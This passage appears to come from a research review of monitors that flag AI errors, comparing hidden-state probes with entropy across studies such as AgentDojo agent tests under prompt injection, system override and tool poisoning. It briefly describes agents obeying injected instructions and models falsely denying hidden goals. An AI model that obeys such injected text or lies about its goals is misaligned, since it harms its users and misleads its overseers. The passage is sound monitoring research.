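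Adding activations to the nine measurements raised the AUROC by 0.067, with an interval from −0.001 to +0.137, which just includes zero. But the nine measurements are a weak baseline. They include entropy, yet together they did worse than entropy alone, probably because 135 problems are too few to fit so many weights well. The gain over entropy alone is 0.045.

The target also favors output signals, because a problem is labeled sensitive based on a change in the model's output probabilities. A monitor still couldn't calculate the label directly, since that requires four versions of each question and the correct answer.

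### Tool calls under attack

Entropy did better in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026), which tested AI agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as banking and travel booking by calling software tools. A step counted as wrong if the agent's calls didn't match the reference solution, including the choice of tool, its inputs and the call order.

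They ran the agents normally and under three kinds of attack. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. System override and tool poisoning, as the names suggest, target the agent's governing instructions and its tools. They trained the probes only on normal runs and tested each probe on tasks left out of its training data. The table compares the probes' AUROC for wrong calls with that of the mean entropy over the call's tokens.

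| Condition | GLM-4.6V-Flash: probe, entropy | Qwen2.5-7B: probe, entropy | Qwen2.5-14B: probe, entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.699, 0.718 | 0.621, 0.799 | 0.695, 0.736 |
| Prompt injection | 0.676, 0.723 | 0.642, 0.819 | 0.702, 0.763 |
| System override | 0.621, 0.711 | 0.575, 0.782 | 0.431, 0.758 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.711, 0.733 | 0.642, 0.799 | 0.731, 0.759 |

Entropy scored higher in all twelve comparisons. They aren't twelve independent confirmations, because the same tasks appear under every condition and model.

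Bhandari and Lingthep made 72 comparisons, using two measures of accuracy and three output-based signals: entropy, log-probability, and agreement between repeated attempts. With a 5 per cent threshold and no real differences, about 3.6 of the 72 would look significant by chance. They therefore applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. Only six differences remained significant, all for Qwen2.5-14B under system override and all favouring the output-based signals. They found 22 significant differences with a second method, which estimates uncertainty by resampling tasks.

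The evidence that entropy beats the probe is therefore strong in one case and weaker elsewhere. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gaps of 0.16 to 0.21 are large enough to matter in practice, although none passed the stricter test. Under system override, Qwen2.5-14B's probe scored 0.431, which is worse than guessing, so what it had learned from normal runs no longer applied.

Entropy needs no training, so it can't go wrong in this way, although its level could still shift and make an old alarm threshold useless. The probes also had little training data, with 1,027 records for the three models together. Most predictions came from a separate probe for each step of a task, and for Qwen2.5-14B such a probe has more than 5,000 weights.

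The comparison also leaves out 311 steps at which the agent should have called a tool but didn't. Entropy was averaged over the tokens of the call, so it can't be computed for these steps, but the probe could still score them. They may include failures that a monitor should catch. An output signal could cover them if it used the text the agent wrote instead of a call.

### Why the results differ

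One difference between the tests is timing. In DECOY, both detectors used the same pass through the model. In the AgentDojo test, the probe used activations from the end of the prompt, before the agent wrote the call, while entropy was measured on the call itself. If the agent spreads probability over several possible tokens when writing an account number halfway through the call, the average entropy rises, but the earlier activations may show no sign of that uncertainty.

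Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found the same advantage for signals that cover a whole answer. They gave 500 trivia questions to seven models and predicted wrong answers either with a probe on one of the first five token positions or with confidence over the whole answer. Confidence did better in the five largest models. For Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.752, compared with 0.671 for the probe and 0.630 for a probe applied before the first token. The abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, for Pythia-6.9B, but the AUROCs in the results differ by 0.101.

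The distribution for the first token is available before the software draws that token, and the DECOY baseline used its entropy at that point. Roy and colleagues argue that early warning is the real benefit of probes because output signals exist only after the model starts to write. This is true of a signal averaged over the answer, but not of first-token entropy. A fair test of early warning would compare the probe with this entropy.

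The layer a probe reads also matters. The AgentDojo probe used the last layer, where a probe is most likely to duplicate information already in the logits. DECOY's probe worked best at layer 18 of 28, and GPT-2's output-independent signal was strongest at layer 8 of 12.

The largest gap in favour of probes comes from testing a different target, whether the context contained a planted error. Goel and colleagues' probes detected the error with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants, while none of the output signals they report exceeded 0.70. Peak entropy scored exactly 0.500 in the instruction-tuned models they show. A signal that took the same value in every case would also score 0.500, so the comparison with peak entropy may be uninformative.

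The probe's AUROC jumped from 0.5 to about 0.9 after a single layer. That seems too early for the model to have checked the arithmetic, so the probe may partly have recognised numbers that looked out of place. Goel and colleagues tested for this by holding out whole types of error, such as results ten times too large, and report that the probe still detected them.

The same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong. This may help explain why the output signals failed, because the top logits carry little information about facts that hardly affect the answer, as Fedzechkina and colleagues found with vision-language models.

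| Experiment | Target property | What the probe reads | Output signal | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia text | Loss on the next token | One layer at the current token | Confidence at the same token | Most of the probe's signal is confidence |
| Mishra and colleagues | Whether an irrelevant detail will lower the probability of the answer | Layer 18, end of the prompt | Entropy from the same pass | No clear difference |
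| Bhandari and Lingthep | Wrong tool call | Last layer, end of the prompt | Average entropy over the call | Entropy higher throughout |
| Roy and colleagues | Wrong answer to a trivia question | Best layer at one of five early positions | Confidence over the answer | Confidence higher in the five largest models |
| Goel and colleagues | Planted error in the context | Best layer, last token or average over the prompt | Six signals over the response | Probe far higher |

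None of these targets is deception. An AgentDojo agent that obeys an attacker makes a wrong call, but the label doesn't distinguish this from an ordinary mistake. Hollinsworth and colleagues made the closest comparison on lies, using false denials of hidden goals. However, the margin that matched their probe came from a follow-up question about honesty, not from the original answer.

### What a fair comparison needs

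Both detectors should run at the same moment. If the goal is to stop a bad action before it happens, the comparison should use the activations and the next-token distribution at the end of the prompt. If the monitor can run after the answer is complete, the probe should also read every token of the answer, and researchers should average its scores the same way they average entropy.

The probe and the output-signal detector should also be fitted to the same labels. Mishra and colleagues fitted the entropy baseline this way, and the same could be done with a larger set of output signals, including margins between relevant words. Choosing the probe's layer is part of the fitting, so it should use only the training data. When the test involves an attack, both detectors should be trained on normal runs and then tested on the attack without adjustment. Cases that one detector can't score have to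 stay in the count, or the result will describe only the cases it can score.

When results are close, the ranking can depend on the measure of success, so the measure should be chosen in advance. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a linear probe had the best Brier score after calibration (0.184), ahead of a confidence signal (0.187) and entropy (0.189), but the confidence signal had the lowest calibration error.

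Differences this small require paired statistics and many more cases. Hard cases tend to lower both detectors' scores, so an interval for the difference is more informative than a separate interval for each detector. DECOY's interval extended about 0.108 on either side of its centre. Interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so distinguishing a difference of 0.033 from zero would take about 1,400 problems instead of 135.

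Finally, researchers should test both signals together against the best detector that uses only the output. Adding a probe to a badly fitted combination, as in DECOY, can make the probe look more valuable than it is. The combined detector should also flag no more cases than the baseline. If each flags 20 per cent of answers, any extra errors the combined detector catches are due to the probe rather than to flagging more answers.
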